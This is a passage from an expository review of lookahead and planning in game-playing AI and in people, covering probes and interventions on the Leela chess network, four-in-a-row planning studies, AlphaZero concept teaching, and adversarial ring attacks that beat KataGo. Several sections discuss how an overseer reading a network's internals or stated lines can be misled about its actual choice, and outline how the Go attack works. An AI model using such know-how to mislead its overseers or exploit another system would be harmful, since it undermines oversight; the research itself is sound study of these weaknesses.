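One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the destination square of the third ply to that of the first. The head has 4,096 connections between squares, and a single number sets the strength of each. When the researchers set only the connection between these two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing all the other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

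Other heads appear to help the network work out what the later move would achieve. They connect squares in patterns that resemble how particular pieces move. By inspecting these patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. In a puzzle where a rook will move to h4, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the square the rook would come from. The network could still represent the rook's move but had less access to information about what the rook would attack from h4.

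Blocking the heads that matched the piece lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. This is stronger evidence of lookahead than the importance of h4 alone, because there is no rook on h4 yet and the network's choice still depends on what one could do there.

To read the third-ply move directly, the researchers trained a probe that compares the activity at every square with the activity at the first move's destination, then picks the square where the third-ply move is most likely to end. A second probe predicts where that piece would come from. On puzzles it had not been trained on, the first probe found the destination with up to 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so most of the first probe's accuracy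 depended on what the network had learned in training.

### How far the network looks ahead

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer puzzles. The fifth ply also affected the network's first move in most types of puzzle, though its importance varied widely. Probes still recovered some information about the seventh ply, but with low accuracy. The seventh ply is the player's fourth move, counting the one they are about to make, so it is much closer than what a chess player would call "seven moves ahead".

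The effect depended on where the pieces landed. A later move mattered most when the opponent had just captured the player's piece on the square it had moved to, and the player then moved somewhere else. It mattered least when the player recaptured on the square where the opponent had landed. The same pattern appeared at different points in a sequence, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of having a separate one for each number of moves ahead.

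Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line at a time and reserved the word "search" for comparing several. Cruz tested for such a comparison in 609 puzzles where the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the first move of one line made the network favour the other. Disrupting the third ply of one line often had the same effect, even though that ply comes after the choice between the lines. The network therefore does more than compute what follows its top-ranked move.

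This is evidence for a small search in the sense used by Jenner and colleagues. Nobody has shown that the network builds a complete position for each future ply or goes through a list of candidate moves as de Groot's players did. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot keep returning to a difficult line for as long as necessary, as Leela's external search program can.

### Selected puzzles and learned patterns

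Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept only about 22,500. They discarded puzzles where a weak network found any of the player's moves, where Leela failed to find the solution or where the opponent's reply was hard to predict. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before the selection, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. Most of the effects were weaker when the two squares differed, and in those puzzles the single connection in the twelfth-layer head no longer mattered more than all the others combined.

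The researchers reply that they set out to show that the network looks ahead in some positions, and did not claim that it does so in every position. They also chose the puzzles without using the results of their tests on the network's internal activity. This is a good answer to the objection that they selected puzzles for showing the effect, but it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

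A harder objection is that the network could have learned whole tactical patterns. It may have learned from many positions in which a knight sacrifice opens the way for a rook that the rook's destination is important. Disrupting the activity on that square would then spoil its recognition of the pattern without interrupting any lookahead. The results for the matching piece heads count against a simple version of this idea, because they show that the network uses the effects of a particular piece on a square that piece has not reached. The network also reuses one mechanism at several distances, which makes memorised sequences less likely. But Cruz concludes that the evidence is not enough to distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing the network on positions unlike those in training, or on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns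 would help less.

The two explanations may be compatible. In Chase and Simon's account, people also use learned patterns to find the moves worth considering. The interventions still support the view that Leela plans in these puzzles, even if much of what it plans comes from learned patterns.

### A solution that the last layers overrule

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network sometimes looks ahead to the right solution and then plays a different move. They passed the activity at each layer directly to the part of the network that selects a move, to see which move the network would have played if the later layers had added nothing. In some puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the correct move, but the network's final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters similar to those of Jenner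 and colleagues.

The signs of lookahead also appeared in these puzzles. The third-ply square had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move, and a probe identified the third-ply move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention heads, so the final processing step must have changed the choice.

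The correct lines involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To test this, they shifted the activity in a late layer so the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation but doesn't fully establish it. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those for which no layer had found the answer. Besides letting the network play solutions it had already found, the change evidently made it more likely to play risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The change led the network to solve 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 that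 it had solved before.

The training objective is unlikely to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the targets would have favored the correct move. A preference for safe moves probably works well in most games and carries over to rare positions where it does harm.

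In the experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, a familiar solution kept players from looking where the better one was. By contrast, Leela's earlier layers favour a better move that its late layers then discard. An overseer who read only the line favoured in the middle layers would expect a sacrifice, but Leela would play a quiet move.

### Naming a line and extracting one

A chess player can say "bishop takes knight, pawn takes bishop, then I move my queen" before touching a piece. A listener can follow these moves on a board, look for a better reply and object, even if the player leaves out why the capture came to mind or is wrong about how thoroughly they looked for alternatives.

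The Leela network outputs only probabilities for its next move. Researchers trained probes on thousands of puzzles with known solutions to recover a later move, and they needed interventions to show that this later move influenced the network's choice of next move. Neither method produces a commentary that a person could follow during a game.

A simpler way for an overseer to get a readable line from the network is to play its top move, then its best reply, and so on. This shows what the network would do in each later position, but not whether those later moves influenced its choice of the first one. A probe gives more direct evidence about that, but its reported accuracy applies to puzzles with a single best line. An ordinary position with several reasonable continuations has no known solution to check the probe's output against.

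## Four-in-a-row: how far ahead people look

De Groot could count only the chess moves that his players mentioned. To estimate how far people look ahead without relying on what they say, researchers can fit a search model to a player's moves and measure how deep the fitted model searches. Chess is poorly suited to this because individual players' moves have been hard to predict with models. Many laboratory tasks are instead too shallow. In the circle task, for example, the tree was never more than five moves deep, so nobody could plan further than that.

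*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game called four-in-a-row to avoid both problems. Two players take turns placing a piece on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. Players can choose any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom of a column. The rules are simple, but there are about 12 quadrillion positions in which the game is still going, so skilled players have plenty of room to look far ahead.

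### How the model chooses a move

The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. In simplified form, the score is

V = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + noise

Each n is how often a pattern appears among the player's pieces, minus how often it appears among the opponent's. Each w is the weight the player gives to that pattern. The noise is a random number that makes the model's choices vary, as people's do.

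The model then refines these scores by best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches the better move first and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that is worst for Black, so Black's move is now worth only 0.3. That is less than 1.8, so the model searches the other move next. It repeats this until a random stopping point, then plays the move with the highest score.

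Two other parts of the model help it make humanlike mistakes. Before each search, it randomly leaves out some of the patterns on the board, as if the player had failed to notice them. It also prunes moves with low scores, so it can miss a winning line that begins with an unpromising move.

The researchers used each person's moves to estimate the pattern weights, the rate of oversights, the size of the search tree, the pruning threshold and the amount of noise. They defined planning depth as the number of moves in the sequence where both sides play their best moves in the finished tree. A depth of five covers three moves by the player and two by the opponent.

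### Testing the model

In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit. The researchers fitted the model to four-fifths of each person's moves and used it to predict the rest. It predicted 40.8% of them correctly. On a board with 20 empty squares, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives and found that the patterns, the tree search and the oversights were all necessary. The need for tree search is evidence that people look ahead in this game.

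Another 40 people played against a computer, then chose between two given moves in a series of positions and rated their chances of winning in others. Using only their earlier games, the model predicted 58.6% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing, and its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.377. These figures are low partly because the researchers picked positions that were hard for both the players and the model. The model still predicted people better than an ideal player that always makes an objectively correct choice, so it had captured some of what was individual about their play.

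The researchers also asked 30 observers to watch stretches of play about nine moves long and judge whether people or the model had made the moves. The observers had spent an hour playing against versions of the model, and they learned after each judgement whether they were right. They were correct only 55.4% of the time. This shows that the model's moves look human, but a planner can make the same moves by a different method, as the Tower of Hanoi illustrates.

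Eye movements are better evidence about the method. Ten people played while a camera tracked their gaze, and the researchers compared the empty squares they looked at with the squares the model visited during its search. The average correlation was 0.535, although the researchers had fitted the model only to these people's moves, not to their gaze. Lines of up to seven moves contributed to the match, so it does not come only from people looking at squares where they might move next. However, the comparison combined all the looks in a turn into one map, so a person who considered the same squares in a different order would have produced the same result.

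The model also predicted how long people took to move, with an average correlation of 0.351. This required adding a rule that ends the search once further steps are unlikely to change the decision. The rule also affects the estimates of depth.

### What changes with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their Elo ratings rose by about 90 points, enough for a player to score about 63% against their earlier self. Fitted depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, from roughly five to roughly six, and people overlooked fewer patterns. Their pattern weights did not become more accurate. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the improvement to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, but the margins of error are so wide that either could be the larger. People also played faster in later sessions, so they did not gain depth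 by taking longer over each move.

The same trends appeared among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a mobile app. Over those games, fitted depth rose by a little under one move and oversights became slightly rarer. The app players' pattern weights did improve, but they had started out worse than those of the laboratory players.

To check whether the depth estimate measures how much people compute, the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Estimated depth rose by about 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits, as expected if people use extra time to search. But people did not play any better with more time. By the model's estimate, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit. This explanation is possible, but it is odd that people would overlook more when they have more time.

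A more general worry is that players may use patterns the model lacks. If they learn to value such a pattern, they may choose moves that the model can explain only by a deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could distinguish depth from the weights of the patterns in the model, and that the effect of practice held up in alternative versions of the model. They acknowledge that nobody can entirely rule out other patterns.

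### Depth and pattern recognition

Chase and Simon explained chess skill mainly by learned patterns, which bring good moves to mind without a deeper search. In *Searching for answers* (2023), a comment on the four-in-a-row experiments, Gobet and Waters ask whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing such patterns or from looking ahead. They say the study contributes to this debate and accept that players searched more deeply as they improved.

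The experiments are still consistent with the older view. When 38 people reconstructed positions from memory, the stronger players were better specifically at reproducing the patterns that the model uses to score a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts look further ahead partly because they see these patterns more clearly and can therefore evaluate more positions in the same time. The fall in oversights also fits the older view, since noticing a pattern on the board is a kind of recognition.

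Pattern knowledge also plays a smaller role in four-in-a-row than in chess. People in the laboratory seemed to know from the start which patterns mattered, whereas chess has many that take years of experience or teaching to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts in more complex games to know patterns better as well as search deeper. Even in four-in-a-row, the relative importance of search depth and pattern knowledge may depend on who is playing. In *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*, Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues tested players aged 8 to 25 and found that depth, pattern weights and oversights all contributed to playing strength.

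### Asking players what they are considering

A fitted depth of five or six surprised the researchers, because players' own remarks and earlier studies had suggested smaller numbers. *Studying Human Planning with the "Think-Aloud" Method*, by Li, Lin and Ma, describes the design and early results of an experiment with the same game that allowed a direct comparison between fitted depth and what players say. Thirty-four people first played about 40 games against computer opponents, and the researchers fitted the model to their moves. The same people then solved ten puzzles while saying everything that went through their minds. They could think for as long as they liked, but had five seconds to move once they were ready.

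Each puzzle had a single best move that led to a forced win in three, four or five moves. People solved an average of 1.79 of the ten puzzles, and nobody solved more than five.

In Lin's think-aloud study (2025), the 34 participants described lines that were 3.53 moves deep on average and considered an average of 5.71 first moves. Twenty-two of them repeated moves, much as de Groot's players had returned to a move they had already examined.

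If a win in three means three moves by the player, the opponent moves twice in between, so a person has to look at least five plies ahead to see the whole win. Most of what people said covered fewer than five plies, which fits how rarely they found the solution.

The more important result is that the people who described deeper lines were not the ones whose games implied deeper planning. The correlation between the two measures was about −0.05 across 34 people. An early analysis by Li, Lin and Ma found a correlation of 0.451, but with only nine people, that could easily have arisen by chance. Even with 34 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3, so the two measures may be weakly related, but they are unlikely to both be good measures of the same thing.

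### Why the two measures disagree

One explanation is that people plan more than they say. As in chess, a player who immediately recognises how a line will end may not describe the rest of it. The fitted model extends its search tree an average of 636 times before each move, whereas Simon and Newell estimated that a person thinking aloud visits about ten states of knowledge a minute. If players do anything like the model's search in a few seconds, they could put only a tiny part of it into words.

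People don't say everything they think, which explains why the spoken depth is lower but doesn't easily explain the missing correlation. If everybody left out about the same share of their plans, the deepest planners would still describe the longest sequences of moves. To remove the correlation, the share would have to differ so much between people that spoken depth mostly reflected how talkative they were.

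Another explanation is that the model gives the wrong depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that a fitted depth of five does not mean that a person has an equally definite plan for each of the next five moves. The noise in the scores adds up along a line, so the later moves are only loosely planned. The model also stops at random and often keeps searching after its decision has settled, which people tend not to do. Ending the search early lowers the estimated depth, by an amount that depends on a threshold the researchers cannot determine from people's moves. Depth increased with expertise across a range of thresholds, so the increase is better established than the estimated depth.

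The think-aloud group gives another reason for doubt. Li, Lin and Ma fitted the model to 28 of its members and got an average depth of 7.2, higher than in the earlier experiments. This was even though the schedule allowed only about 25 minutes for the 40 games, less than 40 seconds per game, and van Opheusden and colleagues had found that people plan less deeply when they have less time. Fitted depth also did not correlate with playing strength among these 28 people (−0.007), although it had in the earlier experiments. The group was small, but if its fitted depths are unrelated to playing strength, their mismatch with what people say is less surprising.

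The two measures also come from different activities. People made quick moves in ordinary games and then had unlimited time for hard puzzles. Someone who plays quickly by habit might still work patiently through a puzzle, in which case both measures could be accurate. Researchers could test this explanation against the others by asking people to think aloud during the games used to estimate depth, or by fitting the model to people's puzzle moves. The existing data cannot show which explanation is right, and all of them may contribute.

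### People playing for the first time

The players in these experiments had at least a few games of practice. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people with no practice. They created 121 games by varying the board size and rules. Players place pieces on a grid and usually try to make a line. In one experiment, each of 302 people played tic-tac-toe and five new games once. The games in this experiment included the 4-by-9 game.

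Collins and colleagues predicted the moves with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. It is a myopic model, which scores each available move by its immediate effect:

score = 2^(length of own line) + 2^(length of line blocked) + 2^(closeness to the centre)

The model scores each possible move in four-in-a-row. Making three in a row adds 8 points, stopping the opponent from completing four adds 16, and completing four adds 32. The most central square is worth one point more than a corner. The model picks a move at random, but higher-scoring moves are much more likely.

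This model predicted people's moves better than a model that moves at random, and better than an Expert Gamer model that searches about five moves deep. It fit the moves best in 37 of the 41 games. It also needs far less computation, evaluating about 27 positions before each move on the 4-by-9 board, compared with almost 13,700 for the Expert Gamer. Late in a game, when there were fewer empty squares, models that search deeper predicted people's moves about as well.

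Another 238 people estimated how likely the first player was to win, and how likely a draw was, in games they had never played. Their answers closely matched those of a model that simulates about six complete games, typically about 15 moves long, with both sides looking only one move ahead. A person who reasoned like this could truthfully report thinking 15 moves ahead without ever comparing alternatives more than one move deep. It is unclear how far people actually imagine a game, because a version of the model that often stops partway through fitted their answers about equally well.

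In another experiment, 314 people watched recordings of beginners and marked where the player should move next. The one-step model also matched their answers best. An observer who judges moves this way should find a beginner easy to follow, but may be puzzled by a player who gives up an immediate advantage for a later one.

Practice probably explains some of the difference between looking one move ahead and looking five ahead. But van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of about five in the first session, and a similar depth over the first 20 games on the mobile app, so people would have to learn remarkably fast for practice to explain all of it. Differences between the models probably matter too. The Expert Gamer is based on the four-in-a-row model, but Collins and colleagues gave it the same settings for every player, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted theirs to each person.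 The Expert Gamer also scores the whole board instead of the effect of a single move, so it differs from the Intuitive Gamer in more than depth. Its poor predictions show that one particular deep search does not describe beginners, but beginners may still sometimes look two or three moves ahead.

### What counts as human depth

There is therefore no single human depth in four-in-a-row to compare with a machine's. A program that wrote out lines four moves deep would look slightly further ahead than people do if their depth were measured by what they say, but less far if it were measured by fitting a depth to their moves. The comparison makes sense only if researchers use the same method for both, and even then the method may suit one better than the other. Comparisons within one method, such as the finding that practice increases fitted depth, are safer because an error in the scale would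 affect both sides similarly.

When a player describes three or four moves, an overseer cannot assume that the player based the choice only on those moves, or that players who describe longer sequences plan further ahead in ordinary play.

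## AlphaZero-type programs: what experts can learn from them and where they fail

Researchers have also trained programs to play four-in-a-row, so they can study people and machines in the same game. These programs follow the design of AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go without studying human games. AlphaZero has a trained network, as Leela does, and runs an explicit tree search before every move.

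### How AlphaZero chooses a move

For each position, the network produces a policy and a value. The policy gives every legal move a probability and serves as a list of suggested moves. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program then runs Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program includes the estimate in the average for every move that led there. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest score. In simplified form,

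score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, and P is the probability the policy assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that took the move, and c sets how strongly the search follows the policy.

Suppose c is 1 and all of the first 100 simulations took move A, which has a probability of 0.6 and an average value (Q) of 0.1. A's score is about 0.16. Move B is untested, so its Q is zero. If the policy gave B a probability of 2%, its score is 0.2 and the search tries it next. If the policy gave it 0.1%, its score is only 0.01, and if A's average doesn't change, the search won't try B for about 11,000 simulations. So even a long search can miss a good move if the policy gave that move too low a probability.

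After the search, the program plays the move that received the most simulations. It learns from games against itself, in which training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the predicted value and z is the actual result. For each legal move, p is the policy's probability and π is the share of the search's simulations that went to that move. The network learns to predict results and to immediately propose moves that previously took a search to find. Better proposals improve the next searches, which provide better examples to learn from.

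*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that a trained AlphaZero played considerably worse when it had to choose moves from its policy alone, without search. It also reports that in some positions the policy favoured a winning move while the value predicted a loss. In those positions, an overseer who treated the value as the reason for the move would misunderstand the choice.

### Strong four-in-a-row agents that fail puzzles

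In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero-type agents on four-in-a-row. The best eight had Elo ratings about 90 points above the strongest human player's.

In Lin's 2025 thesis, AlphaZero-type agents searched more deeply and evaluated positions more accurately as they trained, much as people do with practice. But the quality of the moves the network proposed explained most of their playing strength. Chase and Simon explained the skill of chess masters in a similar way.

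Lin and colleagues trained probes to test whether the network had learned patterns that people use in the game. The probes detected three in a row clearly but found hardly any sign of two in a row. That gap could matter because a player usually has to build pairs before threatening to complete a line. However, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form the probe cannot detect.

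The agents then attempted 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. According to the conference paper, they failed to find the forced win in 45% of them. A later workshop paper by Lin and colleagues, with the same title, reports a failure rate of 93%. Different scoring may explain part of the increase. The thesis scores whether an agent found the best move, and an agent that misses it may still have a slower way to win. The 93% figure therefore doesn't mean that the agents would have failed to win 93% of these positions.

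In one puzzle it failed, an agent blocked its opponent's patterns instead of building its own threats. This may do little harm in ordinary games, where an opponent will often make a mistake later, but it fails in a puzzle where the agent must find the quickest win.

Lin and colleagues tried to repair the weakness by adding a scoring function from the human four-in-a-row model to both the policy and the value. The function included pairs of pieces, whether or not they were adjacent. The agents had solved 7% of the puzzles before the change, and the workshop paper reports a "15% improvement in puzzle-solving accuracy". If this means 15 percentage points, which is the more plausible reading, the agents then solved 22% and still failed more than three-quarters of the puzzles. If it means a relative increase of 15%, they solved 8%, or about one more puzzle out of 92.

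The improvement supports the idea that the agents lacked useful knowledge about pairs. It would be stronger evidence if a different scoring function of similar complexity had failed to help.

Lin and colleagues describe the failures as a gap between the agents' strategies and humanlike planning, but the conference paper reports no human scores on its puzzles. The nearest comparison is Lin's think-aloud experiment, in which people solved about 18% of similar puzzles, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The agents' results show that winning games and solving puzzles are different abilities, but they don't show that people are good at the puzzles.

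### Finding concepts that people may not have

A program can also learn concepts that its human opponents don't know. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many concepts in AlphaZero's chess network correspond strongly to human ones, although the program trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

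They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, written as a list of numbers, v. To find one, they took a position and compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a v that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) is its activity after t moves of the worse line. The product on each side measures how strongly the concept is present. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most of the numbers to zero.

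This method uses the search as well as the network, so it can find ideas that develop over several moves. To make these ideas more likely to be advanced, Schut and colleagues chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

The researchers tested whether each resulting direction represented a concept that could be taught. They collected other positions that fitted the concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which initially agreed with the final version's preferred move less than 20% of the time. A concept counted as teachable if this student improved on positions it had not seen. The test removed 97.6% of the directions. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the benefit didn't come merely from copying a stronger player.

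The researchers then checked for novelty by trying to reconstruct each concept from the network's patterns of activity, first on AlphaZero's own games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test is objective, but it measures novelty relative to a sample of games as the network represents them, so a grandmaster could already know an idea that rarely appears in those games.

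*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, discusses a position in which most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. The preprint gives a 15-ply line ending in the assessment that White is better, but a strong player could follow every move and still have to work out why the plan is good.

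### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted a new set. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle represented or described the concepts to them in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

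| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues list the last change as 6 points, which would be right for seven out of 16. Altogether, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

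The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and each change was a whole number of puzzles, so the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The players probably improved, but the size of the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests.

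It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing a series of surprising solutions may have taught them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. A control group that studied lines from unrelated positions before solving the same final puzzles could have settled this. The researchers made that comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. Random assignment of puzzles to the two tests prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder.

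The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, then retreated it to e3 after Black attacked it with a pawn. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. He described a plan from another puzzle as "not natural".

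Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. So people may learn to find a program's moves even if no one can name the idea behind them. That would help an overseer anticipate the program but would not give them a rule for checking when the idea applies.

### What Go professionals learned

Go provides evidence from many more players. When AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. Since a similar program became publicly available in 2017, human players' moves have matched such a program's much more often.

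*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares the decisions of 357 Korean professional Go players with a program's, before and after strong programs appeared. The data cover 1.3 million moves from 30,995 matches. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises earlier research on Go, reports that the quality of professionals' moves stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in under two years, about two percentage points above where it started. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

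The timing suggests that watching AlphaGo's games was less useful to players than having their own copy of a program, where they could enter a move they preferred and see the reply. Schut and colleagues propose similar chess experiments, in which grandmasters would play their rejected moves against AlphaZero to find out what was wrong with those moves.

Other changes in professional Go could also explain the better play, but a natural experiment makes this less likely. *Computers and chess masters* reports that players in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life may have affected their play in other ways, but the comparison provides some of what the grandmaster experiment lacked.

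*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) finds that players' decisions improved after move 20 as well as in the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that did not appear in any earlier game, so players could not have memorised the best reply. The later improvement suggests that they had learned something they could apply to new positions, and had not just memorised the program's opening moves without understanding them.

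*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that certain shifts in opening play look less "alien" when compared with the long history of human Go. The programs may partly have revived or extended ideas that people had neglected. This is still encouraging for an overseer, because an unfamiliar plan may become understandable with study.

### How superhuman Go programs lose

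No human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Yet people can beat superhuman programs by steering them into a kind of position they misjudge.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers found such positions by training a program to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that uses AlphaZero's methods. The attacking program loses to human amateurs. But according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 97.3% of games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations, or visits, per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

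In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In this attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and losing so many stones decides the game. An amateur who counted the empty points around the ring would see the danger. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

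More search does not reliably prevent this. The attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. A likely reason is that the search depends on the network's value estimates. If the network rates a threatened ring as safe, moves that defend it appear to gain nothing, so the search explores other moves instead.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* offers a possible explanation for such misjudgements. In its experiments, AlphaZero's value estimates were least accurate in positions that it had rarely or never seen in training. The program trains on games against itself, so it may get little practice with types of position that neither side tries to create. An Elo rating has the same limitation, because it summarises results in the positions that opponents happen to reach.

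### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but the program remained vulnerable, which suggests that unfamiliarity with these positions is not the whole problem. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a modified attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had received this training. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the same research, reports that the attacker won 27% at 65,536 visits.

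The developer added positions from the new attacks, and the researchers then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, more elongated ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. These win rates are lower than against the undefended program, so the training made attacks harder. But the network evidently did not learn a general rule for judging whether a ring is in danger, since changing the ring's shape was enough to defeat it again.

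The researchers tried two other defences. In one, they repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Variants of the ring attack beat both. Since the transformer also lost, the weakness is unlikely to come only from how convolutional networks process the board.

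Testing also revealed different failures, such as the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Defences against the known attack had not protected it from this one, and none of the tested defences eliminated KataGo's vulnerability. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these results don't establish how vulnerable later versions are.

Researchers can look for weaknesses more systematically when they know the right answer. Husna and Müller (2024) test KataGo on Go endgame puzzles that an exact solver can fully solve, so they can compare strong play with perfect play. An overseer rarely has such a solver for a whole game, and testing on endgame puzzles might not reveal a weakness that appears earlier.

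### Judging an unfamiliar move

A strange move by a superhuman program is not always a mistake. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 looks like a waste of time but makes a later sacrifice work, while KataGo's failure to defend its ring also looks strange and loses the game. A person watching can't use the programs' ratings to tell the good move from the mistake, because both programs are far stronger than the person.

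The continuation may give the observer something to check. AlphaZero's line includes the pawn move that makes the sacrifice possible, and a grandmaster can compare what happens without that move. KataGo's preferred line would probably leave out the capture of the ring, because the program does not treat the ring as in danger. A player of modest skill could notice this by counting the empty points, without understanding the rest of the plan.

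## Four-in-a-row: what language models write and what they act on

An observer can see the line of play behind an AlphaZero-type program's move only by extracting it from the program's search. Many language models write such lines in words before they move. A model playing four-in-a-row may write that if it plays on one square, the opponent will have to block on another, which leaves a third open for the win. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether the models' moves depend on such passages.

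### A tournament with 27 models

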